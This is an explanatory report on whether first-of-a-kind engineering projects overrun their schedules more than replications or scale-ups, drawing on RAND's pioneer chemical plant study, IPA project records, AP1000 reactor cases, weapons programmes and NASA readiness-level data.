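# First-of-a-kind versus scaled-up engineering as predictors of schedule overrun

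## First-of-a-kind, replication and scale-up: what the terms mean

Large engineering projects usually finish later than planned, and engineers, economists and psychologists have spent decades trying to explain which ones finish latest. One recurring explanation is that a project doing something for the first time tends to run later than one repeating a known build. Suppose two teams each promise a result in four years. One is building a plant around a chemical process that nobody has run commercially, and the other is building its sixth plant to a design whose first five all work. A funder who treats the two dates as equally firm is probably making a mistake, and how large a mistake depends on how much later first attempts run, and why. A team that promises to build the known design at three times the size is harder to classify. Plans in artificial intelligence now include similar promises,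 with some setting dates for research that nobody has completed and others for larger versions of systems that already run.

### Measuring lateness

Schedule overrun, or slippage, is a project's actual duration minus its planned duration, divided by the planned duration. A project that takes twice as long as planned has an overrun of 100%, not 200%. *Potential Cost Reduction in New Nuclear Deployments Based on Recent AP1000 Experience* (Spangler, Qin and colleagues, 2025) puts the time from first concrete to commercial operation at Sanmen 1, a nuclear reactor in China, at about 4.5 years planned and about 9.4 years actual. The overrun is (9.4 − 4.5) / 4.5, or about 109%.

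The size of a schedule overrun depends on whether it is measured to the end of construction or to the end of start-up, the phase in which operators test and debug a finished plant. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981), a RAND Corporation study, covers 44 chemical process plants in the United States and Canada. The owners had planned about three and a half months for start-up on average, but it took an average of seven. The great majority of plants completed it within four months, so a few must have taken far longer.

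It also moves with the plan. People often run together the claim that later copies go faster and the claim that later copies overrun less, and they are separate claims. NETL's *Technology Learning Curve (FOAK to NOAK)* (2012), guidance from the US National Energy Technology Laboratory, gives the standard formula for learning by doing, the fall in cost or build time as people build the same thing repeatedly:

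Y = A · X^(−b), where b = −log(1 − R) / log 2

Y is the cost or time of the Xth unit, A is that of the first, and R is the fraction saved with each doubling of the number built. For experimental technology, NETL suggests an R of 0.06, which makes the fifth unit about 13% cheaper or quicker than the first. The formula doesn't include planned cost or time, so a project can benefit from learning and still overrun. If the first plant took ten years and the fifth takes 8.7, but planners promised the fifth in six, it has overrun its schedule by 45%.

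Abandoned projects have no final duration, so their schedule overrun can't be calculated. The owners of V.C. Summer 2 and 3, two reactors in South Carolina, abandoned them partway through construction. An average over finished projects leaves out such cases and makes the record look better than it was.

### What counts as a first

A first-of-a-kind (FOAK) project uses a design or process that nobody has built and run at commercial scale before. Merrow and colleagues treat a technology as proven only once it has been used commercially, so a process that has worked only in a pilot plant still counts as unproven. They also treat novelty as a matter of degree, ranging from exact repeats of commercial plants to plants at the limit of the technical state of the art.

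Whether a plant is first-of-a-kind depends more on the whole plant than on its parts. NETL notes that even first-of-a-kind power plants consist mostly of mature components. Conversely, a mature plant becomes first-of-a-kind again if the vendor swaps in a large, new, critical subsystem, because the new part may not work smoothly with the old ones.

Whether something is new also depends on whose experience is counted. NETL counts installations separately for each supplier because it holds that competitors do not share enough experience to help one another. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, observes that most projects are new to the organisation attempting them but use well-known technology. A city's first tram line is new in this way, but it is not first-of-a-kind in the strict sense.

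An nth-of-a-kind (NOAK) project is a later copy of a design whose early problems the builders have found and fixed. NETL calls the cutoff "somewhat arbitrary" and reports that people often set it at the fifth plant or later, while *Toward improved cost guidelines for advanced low-carbon technologies* reserves the label for technology that is mature and widely deployed. The number of copies is a poor guide to whether the early problems have been fixed. Costs sometimes rise over the first few plants, as experience with the original reveals that the design needs more or better parts. Merrow and colleagues give three conditions for later plants to perform better: the follow-on plant has to come after the pioneer has started up and run for a while, its designers have to receive what the pioneer's operators learned, and they have to avoid unnecessary improvements that add new uncertainties. Five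 plants built at once to an untested design are therefore all first-of-a-kind in this sense.

### New design, new size

A proposed project can be new in design, in size, in both or in neither, though people tend to treat new design and new size as one question. Road bridges can illustrate the four cases.

| | Size already built | Larger than anyone has built |
|---|---|---|
| **Known design** | Replication: one more motorway overpass from the standard drawings | Scale-up: the same type of girder bridge with twice the span |
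| **New design** | An ordinary overpass in a new composite material instead of steel and concrete | A record span in the new composite |

Replication means building the same design again at the same size. Scale-up means building a known design or process at a larger size than before, which may bring new technical problems.

Scaling up a proven design can require new engineering. Doubling every dimension of a bridge girder multiplies its weight by eight but its cross-sectional area by only four, so the stress from its own weight doubles. At some span the old design can't hold itself up, and the engineers have to change its proportions or choose another type of bridge. The same geometry affects chemical vessels. A vessel twice as wide and twice as tall generates eight times the heat from the same reaction but has only four times the wall area through which to lose it. The larger vessel may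 therefore need a cooling system that the smaller one didn't, even if their drawings look alike. There may also be no supplier that has made parts that big.

Some kinds of growth avoid this. A wind farm with a hundred turbines can use exact copies of the turbines in a farm with ten, so anything new is in the connections between them. The useful question about a bigger project is therefore whether its size changes what the builders need to know.

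The terms are also ambiguous in practice. Merrow and colleagues list "large scale-ups of previously used units" as one form of unproven technology, alongside new chemistry and new equipment. They say a modest enlargement of a standard plant presumably carries almost no risk, but that such plants very occasionally fail. Some of the companies they studied built intermediate pilot plants to avoid scale-up risk, while others were comfortable going straight from the laboratory bench to full size. In nuclear power, Spangler and colleagues classify the CAP1400, an enlarged Chinese derivative of the American AP1000 reactor with bigger fuel assemblies and steam generators, as first-of-a-kind. They classify the CAP1000, which stays close to the original size, as nth-of-a-kind. Exact replication is rare outside factories, and even the CAP1000's builders sourced more parts in China and simplified the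 civil works to suit local codes.

### How novelty could turn into delay

The chain from novelty to schedule overrun starts with missing information. Engineers on a new process give extra design work to the uncertainties they know about, so the trouble comes from the ones nobody has identified. To size the equipment in a process plant, for example, designers need equations for the heat and material flowing through every step, and the best source is data from an earlier plant. If only the last of ten steps is new, earlier plants supply nearly all of the equations, but if the first step is new, designers have to guess its output and therefore the size of all the equipment that receives that output.

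Late design changes come next. During detailed engineering, engineers discover the hidden problems and add to the design to fix them, for example with an extra unit to remove impurities, a more expensive alloy to resist corrosion, or more storage to cover downtime. Because a plant may not run at all without these additions, Merrow and colleagues separate them from discretionary changes of scope, such as a decision to make more of the product.

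Once construction has begun, a design change means rework. After regulators licensed the AP1000 reactors at V.C. Summer and at Vogtle, in Georgia, engineers issued thousands of field change notices and late redesigns. The engineering firm Bechtel audited V.C. Summer and concluded that "the issued design is often not constructible."

New designs also need parts from suppliers who have not made them before. The AP1000 was supposed to save time on site by using large prefabricated modules, but inspectors found an inadequate quality assurance programme at the Louisiana factory that made them, and the remedial work reduced the time saved. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns and Implications* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small fault at this stage delays later work. If a supplier finds an error in the tolerances on a component drawing,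 it sends the drawing back to the reactor vendor. Production stops until the correction arrives, construction crews wait for the component, and the owner pays interest on the loan while the plant is unfinished.

In a regulated industry, design changes can also be slow to approve, since each departure from the licensed design may need new permission. Spangler and colleagues counted 187 requests to amend the American AP1000 licences between 2012 and 2022, spread over almost the whole construction of Vogtle.

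All of these links are plausible, but most can also operate without novelty. Forsyth and colleagues used a cost model to break down the 26 months by which a typical American reactor of the 1980s lagged a well-executed one. They attributed 36.1% of the delay to the supply chain, 32.2% to low productivity on site and 31.7% to rework. These shares depend on the model's assumptions, and they compare typical with good execution, not first with later units. A badly run later unit can have the same delays as a first one. The results also suggest that cost is an unreliable guide to delay, since equipment suppliers caused 40.1% of the delay in the model but only 11.2% of the extra cost. This matters because much of the evidence on novelty concerns cost growth, the amount by which actual cost exceeds an earlier estimate after analysts remove inflation and outside events.

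In the RAND data, errors in plant design rarely delayed construction. Delays came from late materials, labour shortages, low productivity, weather and strikes, while design faults usually stayed hidden until start-up. The order of work may explain the apparent conflict with the reactor case. Owners of pioneer chemical plants sometimes waited to start construction until the detailed design was nearly complete, so there was less on site to tear out. Novelty can still delay these projects at start-up, when the finished plant does not work.

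### Rival explanations

If first-of-a-kind projects run late, the reason may be their size rather than their novelty. They are often very large, and a large project has more contractors to coordinate and more places for a delay to start. If size is the cause, a very large copy would run as late as an equally large original. Merrow and colleagues found no relationship between a plant's size and how close it came to its intended output, which is some evidence against this explanation, though it concerns output rather than schedule.

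Optimism is another possible cause of overruns. Flyvbjerg argues that poor data and poor models don't adequately explain bad forecasts, because honest errors should average out near zero and shrink as forecasters learn. In the transport projects he and his colleagues studied, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail and 20.4% for roads, with no improvement over 70 years. Road projects went over budget even though roads are hardly novel. Reactors also ran late, even though several repeated designs already in service. Power Magazine reports that only one of the 18 that joined the grid in 2021–2023 started up on time.

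This is a good argument that novelty is not the whole explanation, but a weaker argument that novelty does not contribute. Missing information alone biases an estimate downwards, because the problems that engineers discover late almost always require more equipment. Optimism and novelty also reinforce each other, because estimators are freest to assume the best where the details do not yet exist.

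Promoters also deliberately understate schedules or budgets to win approval over competing projects, which Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation. He expects it to outweigh honest optimism where political and organisational pressure is high, and the reverse where pressure is low. Merrow and colleagues found a similar practice in companies. Managers sometimes rejected an estimate as too high and sent it back, and the reduced estimate was routinely less accurate than the original, which was itself usually too low. They excluded those cases from their analysis of cost growth, which was sensible for isolating the effect of technology.

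Separating these causes takes comparisons between new and familiar projects of similar size, planned under similar incentives. Few datasets offer that cleanly.

### Inside and outside views

A forecaster who takes the inside view works from the project's own plan, including its tasks, its resources and the obstacles its team can foresee. This approach "anchors predictions on plans and scenarios" (*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*).

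A forecaster who takes the outside view sets aside the project's details and asks how long similar projects took. Reference class forecasting does this systematically by placing the project within the distribution of outcomes from comparable finished projects.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman usually illustrates the outside view, a forecast based on similar past projects, with the story of a team he joined to write a school curriculum in Israel. The team estimated that it needed 18 to 30 more months. A curriculum expert on the team, asked to recall comparable teams, said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later, an overrun of 220% against even its most cautious estimate. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside view in this case "surely a fluke" and claims only that a well-chosen class of past projects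 gives a roughly correct forecast.

The copying team's reference class is its own five finished plants. The pioneering team first has to decide which finished projects resemble its own, and Flyvbjerg acknowledges that this is harder when the technology is new and unfamiliar.

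## Statistical models of pioneer chemical and energy plants

A team with no close precedent can still compare its project with others that were equally new, even if those projects made a different product. In 1978, RAND began a study based on this principle for the US Department of Energy, which wanted to know what plants for turning coal and oil shale into liquid fuel would actually cost. Firms had finished too few of these plants for statistical analysis, so Merrow and colleagues gathered records of chemical plants with similar engineering. They looked for features that could be measured early in a project and were associated with inaccurate forecasts.

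### The sample and the cost estimates

Thirty-four firms, mostly oil and chemical companies, supplied about 400 items of data on each plant. The 44 plants in the final sample cost an average of $175 million each in 1980 dollars. RAND asked for plants with some technical change, so the sample leans towards novelty, though nine plants had no new process steps and provide a baseline. The firms chose which plants to submit, on condition that they did not pick one only because its costs or output had gone wrong.

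For 40 of the plants, the firms had kept 106 usable estimates of capital cost, between one and five per plant. Merrow and colleagues divided each estimate by the plant's final cost. A ratio of 1 means the estimate was exact, and a ratio of 0.5 means the plant cost twice the estimate.

Before comparing estimated and actual costs, the team adjusted them for changes the estimators could not have foreseen. They removed the inflation allowance that most estimates included, then restated all costs in 1980 dollars. From the actual costs they subtracted what the firms reported spending because of strikes, bad weather, shortages, or regulations introduced after the estimate. For nine estimates, the owner had later changed the plant's capacity or products, so the team multiplied the estimate by (final capacity / original capacity)^k. They set k at 0.6 where the owner had enlarged a single production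 line and at 0.9 where the owner had added parallel lines. With these exponents, doubling capacity adds about 52% to a plant's cost if one line is enlarged and about 87% if a second, identical line is added, which gives firms a commercial reason to scale up instead of copying.

These outside shocks explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall. Merrow and colleagues had expected new environmental and safety rules to be a major cause of low estimates, and they admit that "we were almost completely wrong." The rules did raise costs, but estimators had mostly anticipated them.

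The rest of the shortfall depended heavily on the stage of the project. During project definition, which precedes detailed engineering, the owner fixes the plant's basic layout, process flows and major equipment, and starts to examine sites.

| Stage of the project | Error that firms expected | Average ratio of estimate to actual cost | Standard deviation | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | ±40% | 0.49 | 0.23 | 7 |
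| Between research and the end of project definition | ±30% | 0.62 | 0.23 | 18 |
| End of project definition | ±20% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 30 |
| Engineering at least 30% complete | ±10% | 0.83 | 0.12 | 27 |
| Engineering nearly complete | ±5% | 0.93 | 0.08 | 24 |

Firms expected some estimates to be too high and others too low, but most were too low. Even the last estimates, which engineers make with firm bids in hand, fell 7% short on average. Few plants had an estimate at every stage, so the rows describe partly different plants, and the rise from 0.49 to 0.93 does not show how estimates for a typical plant changed.

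### Eight measures of novelty

Merrow and colleagues measured the novelty of chemical plants in eight ways. They correlated each measure with the cost ratio and with the plant's output in months 7 to 12 after start-up, as a percentage of design capacity. A negative correlation in the table means that more novelty went with a worse result. The heat and material balances are the flow equations that designers need to size the equipment.

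| Measure of novelty | Correlation with cost ratio (106 estimates) | Correlation with output (43 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of capital cost in commercially unproven technology | −0.53 | −0.33 |
| Number of new process steps | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| New steps as a fraction of all steps | −0.35 | −0.51 |
| First commercial use in the US or Canada | −0.30 | −0.53 |
| Share of heat and material balances that came from earlier plants | +0.28 | +0.76 |
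| Equipment new to commercial use | −0.18* | −0.45 |
| Technology new to the company | −0.17* | −0.34 |
| Number of new links between proven steps | −0.12* | −0.29* |

*Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

The share of cost in unproven technology was the best single predictor of a low estimate, accounting for about 28% of the variation between estimates (the square of its correlation). The number of new steps was a much better predictor of output, because a plant with continuously linked steps can stop when any one of them fails, and a cheap step can fail as easily as an expensive one.

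Estimators calculate the cost measure from the estimate itself, so if they underprice the new step, its share of the total is too small and the plant looks less novel than it is. This weakness matters most for very new projects.

### The cost equation

Merrow and colleagues then combined several measures in a regression, a method that estimates the effect of each variable while holding the others constant. A first version with three variables, covering unproven technology, impurities and project definition, accounted for 73% of the variation in the cost ratio. The final version has six:

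Ratio = 1.122 − 0.00297N − 0.02125I − 0.01137C + 0.00111V − 0.04011D − 0.0235(D × R)

- **N** is the percentage of the estimated cost in commercially unproven technology. Every 10 percentage points lower the ratio by about 0.03.
- **I** is a score from 0 to 5 for the trouble that impurities caused during development. Impurities build up in recycled streams, corrode equipment and disable catalysts. Each point lowers the ratio by about 0.02.
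- **C** is the number of continuously linked process steps, new or old. Each lowers the ratio by about 0.01, presumably because a longer process gives the estimator more to overlook.
- **V**, for inclusiveness, is the percentage of three items that the estimate covers: land, initial stocks such as spare parts and catalysts, and staff costs before opening. Including all three raises the ratio by 0.11. Merrow and colleagues suspect that these items stand in for the general level of detail.
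- **D** is an index of project definition that runs from 2 (complete) to 8 (none). It adds a score for engineering progress to an average score for knowledge of the site, including its soil and the environmental rules that apply there. Each point of missing definition lowers the ratio by 0.04.
- **R** is 1 if the process is still in research and development and 0 if it has reached a precommercial or commercial stage. When R is 1, each point of missing definition lowers the ratio by about 0.064 instead of 0.04.

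Suppose a firm estimates the cost of a plant with six process steps. The estimate covers one of the three inclusiveness items, so V is 33, and the definition index is 4, close to the sample average. If the plant has no new technology and no impurity problems, the ratio is 1.122 − 0.068 + 0.037 − 0.160, or about 0.93. The firm should expect to pay about 8% more than its estimate.

If half of the estimated cost were in unproven technology, the impurity score were 3, and the process were still in research and development, the ratio would fall to about 0.62, and the plant would cost about 1.6 times the estimate. The unproven technology lowers the ratio by 0.149, the impurities by 0.064, and the unfinished research by 0.094.

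The equation also implies that the cost estimate for a new process would have to be about a third lower than the estimate for the old one for the two plants to cost the same in the end. Merrow and colleagues warn that direct comparisons of estimates will favour the least understood technology.

### Testing the equation

The equation fits its data closely. It accounts for 83% of the variation in the ratio (R² = 0.83), and 100 of the 106 estimates fall within 15 percentage points of the predicted value.

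The equation's measured accuracy overstates how well it would do on other plants, because Merrow and colleagues fitted and tested it on the same 106 estimates. They tried many variables and kept the ones that worked best. The inclusiveness measure, for example, uses three items from a checklist of more than twenty. A search like this will pick up some patterns peculiar to the sample, and the team held back no plants for a separate test.

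The 106 estimates are also not independent, since they come from only 40 plants. The number of process steps and the impurity score barely change between estimates for the same plant, so the effective sample for those variables is closer to 40. The published significance tests assume 106 independent observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The impurity scores may also be biased by hindsight, because company engineers supplied them after the plants were running, when they already knew how each project had turned out.

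Much of the fit also has little to do with novelty. The firm's level of completed engineering, scored so that a high number means little engineering, has a correlation of −0.65 with the cost ratio. That is stronger than the correlation for any of the eight measures of new technology. Estimates for ordinary plants also improve as designers fill in the details.

Bad management is another possible influence, but Merrow and colleagues could not quantify its effect. Myers and Devey (1984), in *How Management Practices Can Affect Project Outcomes*, looked for its effects in the same database but had only enough management data for an exploratory analysis.

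RAND did try the method on another kind of plant. In *An Application of the Pioneer Plants Study Methodology*, Hess, Merrow and Pei (1987) used it to forecast the cost and performance of a first-of-a-kind magnetohydrodynamic power station, which generates electricity by passing a hot conducting gas through a magnetic field. They found the results reasonable but wanted data from four to six power plants before applying the models more widely. Their judgment is weaker evidence than a check against a finished plant would be.

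Merrow later founded Independent Project Analysis (IPA), which advises companies on industrial projects and keeps detailed records of them. *The Successful Management of New Technology Projects* (Merrow, 2024) provides better evidence from a much larger set of projects, just under 1,300 major ones with some new technology. On average, each commercially new process step adds 3.1% to the overrun on the budget that the owner authorised. Estimators increase contingency, the reserve for surprises, by only about 0.3% per new step. Merrow thinks that they understand the risk but that company politics keeps the reserve low.

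The IPA records also support the link between definition and novelty in RAND's equation. A one-point improvement on IPA's index of early planning cuts cost growth by about 3% for a standard project, 6% for a project with four new steps and 9% for one with five. But the coefficients do not transfer well between industries. In oil refining, each new step adds 11% to the overrun, more than three times the average. Merrow's explanation is that refiners innovate too rarely to keep the skill, and usually do so to comply with a regulation nobody in the business wants to spend money on.

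The same person led both studies, and IPA sells advice on the risks it measures. Its records are private, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis. Still, the basic result that more new steps bring larger overruns holds in a sample about thirty times the size of RAND's.

### Output after start-up

Financial plans for process plants usually assume output of 85% to 95% of design capacity. In their first three months, the plants in the RAND sample averaged about 40%. In months 7 to 12 they averaged 72%. In that period, 22 of the 43 plants were still below 85%, and nearly a quarter were at 50% or less. Owners permanently lowered the rated capacity of many in that bottom group, and most of them reported losing money. Plants with no new steps averaged 94%, while those with at least one averaged 66%.

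Merrow and colleagues fitted a second equation to these results:

Output (% of capacity) = 85.8 − 9.69S + 0.33B − 4.12W − 17.9P

S is the number of new steps, and B is the percentage of the heat and material balances that came from earlier commercial plants. W is a score from 0 to 5 for difficulty with waste handling during development, and P is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 otherwise. For a solids plant with three new steps, a quarter of its balances from earlier plants, and a waste score of 2, the equation gives about 39%.

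The R² of 0.90 should be read with the same caution as the cost result. The equation also breaks down at the edge of the data, where it predicts that a liquids plant with nothing new, every balance known and no waste problems will reach 119% of design capacity. The firmer conclusion is that B and S measure different things, because two plants can have the same number of new steps but very different amounts of missing data, depending on where in the process those steps occur.

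The 15 plants that processed solids averaged 49% of capacity, while the 28 liquid and gas plants averaged 84%. Designers had earlier data for about a quarter of the balances in the solids plants, compared with nearly 70% in the others. In the newer IPA data, each new step reduces output by 2.6% in plants that process liquids and gases and by nearly 8% in plants fed with uniform solids. Plants with three new steps that process irregular solids, such as raw ore or municipal waste, produce less than half of what their owners planned.

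Companies often introduced several new steps in one plant when they could have introduced them one at a time. The plants that ran below 40% of capacity had four or more new steps and very little data from earlier plants. *Understanding the Outcomes of Mega-Projects* (Merrow, McDonnell and Arguden, 1988), a later RAND study of 52 very large projects, likewise advises sponsors to question whether a project needs new technology.

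### From cost and output to delay

The 1981 equations cover cost and output, so they provide only indirect evidence about delay. A separate study for RAND's private-sector sponsors, *Understanding process plant schedule slippage and startup costs* (Myers, Shangraw and Devey, 1986), examined schedules.

The inference from cost is weak because a design change made before construction starts can raise the cost without moving the finishing date by much. The 1981 study's only direct observation on this point is that several of the plants with the longest schedule overruns were ones that their owners had accelerated in the early stages. This could mean that skimping on planning causes delay, or that owners in a hurry set dates that nobody could have met.

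The inference from output is stronger because, as Merrow and colleagues point out, a plant that produces nothing in its first year is financially much like one that took another year to build. In the RAND sample, engineering took an average of 20 months and construction 24, often with some overlap, so the average start-up overrun of three and a half months added less than a tenth to the whole schedule. The longest start-up, however, took 34 months.

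IPA has tested the link with schedules directly, and Merrow reports no apparent relationship between new technology and either schedule slip or execution time. This is the hardest finding to reconcile with the expectation that first-of-a-kind projects run late. Merrow calls it an artefact of companies' priorities. Almost half of projects with significantly new technology are schedule-driven, meaning that the team may spend extra to finish sooner, compared with about 30% of all projects. If so, owners are paying to avoid some of the delay that new technology would otherwise cause. The explanation is plausible, but it would be more convincing if Merrow had compared novel and standard projects under equal schedule pressure.

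Start-up, by contrast, becomes longer and less predictable as the number of new steps rises, according to IPA records reported in Nikolopoulos's *Driving Success in Innovative Technology Projects*. The time from the end of construction to steady operation averages over a year for plants that process irregular solids with three or more new steps. IPA's *The Lost Art of Technology Innovation in the Process Industry* notes that its start-up averages leave out plants that never reached steady operation, so the true effect is larger than the averages suggest.

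Older studies that measured the time until a plant worked properly found still longer delays. Hess (1985), in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities*, concluded that engineers typically need four or five years to fix the basic performance problems of an innovative process plant. *Prediction of Plant Startup Progress, Duration, and Lost Capacity* (1981), a study of continuous steel-casting plants, describes six years as not unusual for new processes. It measures from the first good unit to regular production at full capacity, a much more demanding endpoint than RAND's.

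Whether novelty predicts schedule overrun depends on what the promised date refers to. If it is when the plant performs as its owner intended, novelty matters a lot. If it is the end of construction, these data give little reason to expect a novel plant to be later than a familiar one. Even familiar natural gas plants miss the schedules set at authorisation by nearly 30% on average, according to IPA's *Gas Plant Cost, Schedule Targeting Trails Industry Average*, although the industry has had many chances to learn.

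### Joining proven parts

A plant can consist entirely of proven steps that nobody has connected before. About half of IPA's 1,300 innovative projects are of this kind, and Merrow says their teams often do not think of them as innovative.

Merrow and colleagues had expected these new integrations to cause at least occasional trouble in start-up. In the 1981 data, though, their number did not correlate significantly with either cost or output, and adding it to the output equation did not improve the predictions.

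In the later IPA analysis, by contrast, each new integration adds 2.7% to cost growth and half a month to start-up after controlling for new steps. It also reduces output in months 7 to 12 by 4.7% of design capacity. If these effects add up, which Merrow does not establish, a plant with five new integrations would take two and a half months longer to start up, and its output in months 7 to 12 would be lower by nearly a quarter of design capacity.

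The two results can be reconciled, because an effect of 2.7% per link is small relative to the variation in RAND's data, where the cost ratio had a standard deviation of 0.19. A sample of 40 plants would probably not detect it. RAND's correlation with output was −0.29, which is in the same direction as IPA's result but was not statistically significant with 43 plants. IPA's larger sample is the better guide, though even there the cost effect is only just significant (p = 0.04). The evidence for an effect on start-up time is stronger (p = 0.007).

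Connecting proven steps causes trouble when one step breaks down more often than its neighbours or delivers an uneven flow, because the plant may then need unplanned storage between them. Merrow describes a project to make hydrogen from wind power and convert it into a chemical for transport. Near the end of early planning, the team realised it did not know whether the chemical plant could slow down quickly enough when the wind dropped. If it couldn't, the project would need expensive backup power or a different design. That question alone delayed planning by more than six months.

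Merrow notes that when a plant combines existing process steps in a new way, companies never build a small test plant first, so the connections between the steps get their first real test at full size.

### Pilot plants

The usual remedy for new steps is to build a small pilot version first. Merrow and colleagues found no relationship between a company's development facilities and the accuracy of its estimates or the output of its plants, but missing data hampered that analysis. Companies are also more likely to pay for a pilot when the process looks difficult, so the pilots may have helped a great deal and still left those projects no better than easier plants built without them.

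Merrow and colleagues advise that a demonstration plant should at least be big enough to use commercial-size equipment, because their equations do not predict better results for projects that had a pilot plant.

In IPA's figures for the chemical industry, integrated pilot plants, which include the whole process and any recycled streams, cost an average of $59 million and took 29 months from early planning through start-up. Of these plants, 70% produced the essential design data. Process development units, which include only the few steps that are new, cost $30 million and took 28 months, but only 40% produced the data.

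Starting with the cheaper option therefore often costs more overall. If a company starts with a development unit and builds a pilot whenever the unit fails, it will spend about $65 million on average (30 + 0.6 × 59) and wait about 45 months (28 + 0.6 × 29). Going straight to the pilot costs less and saves well over a year, although some pilots fail too. This calculation assumes that the two kinds of facility are used for equally difficult processes, which may not be true.

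Not every process needs a pilot. One development in IPA's database went successfully from the laboratory bench to a commercial plant 350,000 times larger, but it involved only two steps and handled only liquids and gases. IPA finds four features that call for an integrated pilot:

- a large number of linked steps
- several new steps
- solid feedstock
- a stream that the plant recycles internally

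The last of these fits RAND's result on impurities. A contaminant too dilute for a single-pass test to detect can accumulate over weeks of recycling.

Test facilities affect the schedule because they take more than two years, which a plan for the commercial plant may leave out, and because they determine when the design data arrive. According to Merrow, a team can absorb the last essential data up to the middle of the early planning stage, but data that arrive during detailed engineering force major changes and a serious delay. Data that arrive even later will probably result in a plant that underperforms.

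Teams that skip the pilot plant to save time can end up building one anyway. One company went straight from the bench to a commercial plant for recycling plastic, having tested the chemistry only on simulated waste. Partway through the project, it discovered that real waste plastic contains cigarette butts, dirt and chewing gum, and that its process could not handle one of the contaminants. It had to stop and build a pilot plant to find a solution.

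A biofuels team also skipped the pilot to save time, and tried to reduce the risk with a second reactor and extra catalyst. The team was well into detailed engineering when it found that it could not complete the heat and material balances, and it paused the project indefinitely.

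## Technical maturity and delay in weapons and spacecraft programmes

The owner of a chemical plant can open it at half its planned output and fix the faults afterwards. That may be why new technology had a clearer effect on output than on construction finish dates in the RAND and IPA records. Military buyers seldom accept a weapon with half the range they ordered. When a new technology causes problems, they usually pay more, wait longer or both, so a link between novelty and delay should be easier to see in weapons programmes.

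### Ambition and cost in early weapons programmes

Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, studied 22 American weapon systems at RAND, which advised the US Air Force. The sample had nine fighters, three bombers, four cargo or tanker aircraft and six missiles. For each system, they divided the latest available estimate of the average production cost per unit by the earliest. This is the inverse of the ratio used for chemical plants, so a value of 2 means that the estimated cost doubled.

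Two analysts separately adjusted the ratios for inflation and for changes in order size, since each unit costs more when a factory makes fewer. Their average ratios were 3.2 and 2.4. They disagreed most about one missile, for which their ratios were 14.7 and 6.4, so the figures depend a good deal on judgement.

Technical experts then graded the advance that each programme was seeking as small, medium or large, and Marshall and Meckling used the consensus.

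| Technical advance sought | Programmes | Average cost ratio, first analyst | Average cost ratio, second analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

The most ambitious programmes were also the least predictable. In the first analyst's figures, four of the ten cost no more than about 10% above their earliest estimate, while another cost nearly 15 times its estimate. Three of the four accurate estimates were made fairly late in development, when engineers knew much more.

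Marshall and Meckling do not define the three grades, and hindsight may have influenced the experts, as it may have influenced RAND's impurity scores. The cargo aircraft may also look better than they should, because the Air Force tended to develop only those that could compete with commercial aircraft.

The proposed cause is similar to the one for the process plants. Marshall and Meckling believed that estimators priced a fixed design fairly well, and that most of the error came from design changes. For example, a guidance system meant to weigh a few hundred pounds ended up weighing a ton, or a test programme planned around 15 test articles needed 45.

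They had dates for only ten of the 22 systems, and all ten entered service late, by between four months and five years. The ten took on average 1.5 times as long as predicted, and the worst took 2.5 times as long. Budget cuts don't explain the delays, because spending on all ten matched or exceeded the original plan.

Marshall and Meckling add that predicted dates are more accurate for less ambitious projects. Their figures on delay omit the experts' grades, so readers can't check this for the ten systems. They show that novelty was associated with cost growth and that weapons ran late, but not that the novel weapons ran later than the others.

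### Technology readiness levels

An expert's grade of "large" is hard to reproduce. In the 1980s NASA introduced a more explicit measure, the technology readiness level (TRL), which is based on the demonstrations a component has passed.

| Level | What engineers have achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic principles |
| 2 | Formulated a concept for using them |
| 3 | Proved the critical function by analysis and experiment |
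| 4 | Made components work in a laboratory |
| 5 | Made components work in a relevant environment, such as a vacuum chamber |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype or model in a relevant environment, on the ground or in space |
| 7 | Demonstrated a system prototype in space |
| 8 | Finished the actual system and qualified it by testing |
| 9 | Proved the actual system in missions |

The US Department of Defense uses the same scale, with the weapon's own operating environment in place of space.

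Readiness levels are easy to assign but have limits for forecasting. They record the tests a component has passed, not how much work remains. Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*, point out that the steps between levels are unequal and can differ between technologies, so moving from level 5 to level 6 might take months for a battery and years for a new kind of detector. Each level also applies to a single technology, so two components at level 9 may never have worked together.

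### From readiness to a schedule margin

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, linked technology readiness to schedule overrun, a link missing from the earlier weapons data. They used records of the initial readiness, planned duration and final duration of 28 NASA programmes. Their measure of slippage is schedule overrun.

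Because a spacecraft has many components, the team needed one readiness figure for each programme. They averaged the components' readiness levels, weighting each by its share of the programme's cost, and rounded down, so a programme averaging 4.62 counted as level 4. They reasoned that such a programme must include components at level 4 or below, and that these would determine the delay. Like RAND's measure of the share of cost in unproven technology, the average gives a cheap component little influence.

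The programmes fell into five groups, with about six in each.

| Readiness at the start | Observed average overrun | Overrun from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% |

The fitted curve is:

Average overrun = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

Dubos and colleagues fitted a curve to the five group averages. On that curve, each extra level of readiness cuts the expected overrun by about 43%. The curve's R² of 0.94 measures the fit to those averages, so it does not mean that readiness accounts for 94% of the differences between the 28 programmes.

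Those differences were large. The team fitted a second curve to the worst overrun at each level, 20.47 × e^(−0.57 × TRL), which gives 209% at level 4 and 67% at level 6. At every level, at least one programme finished almost exactly on time. Dubos and colleagues were surprised to find punctual programmes at levels 4 and 5. They guessed that these programmes' original schedules had included generous margins, but had no data to check this.

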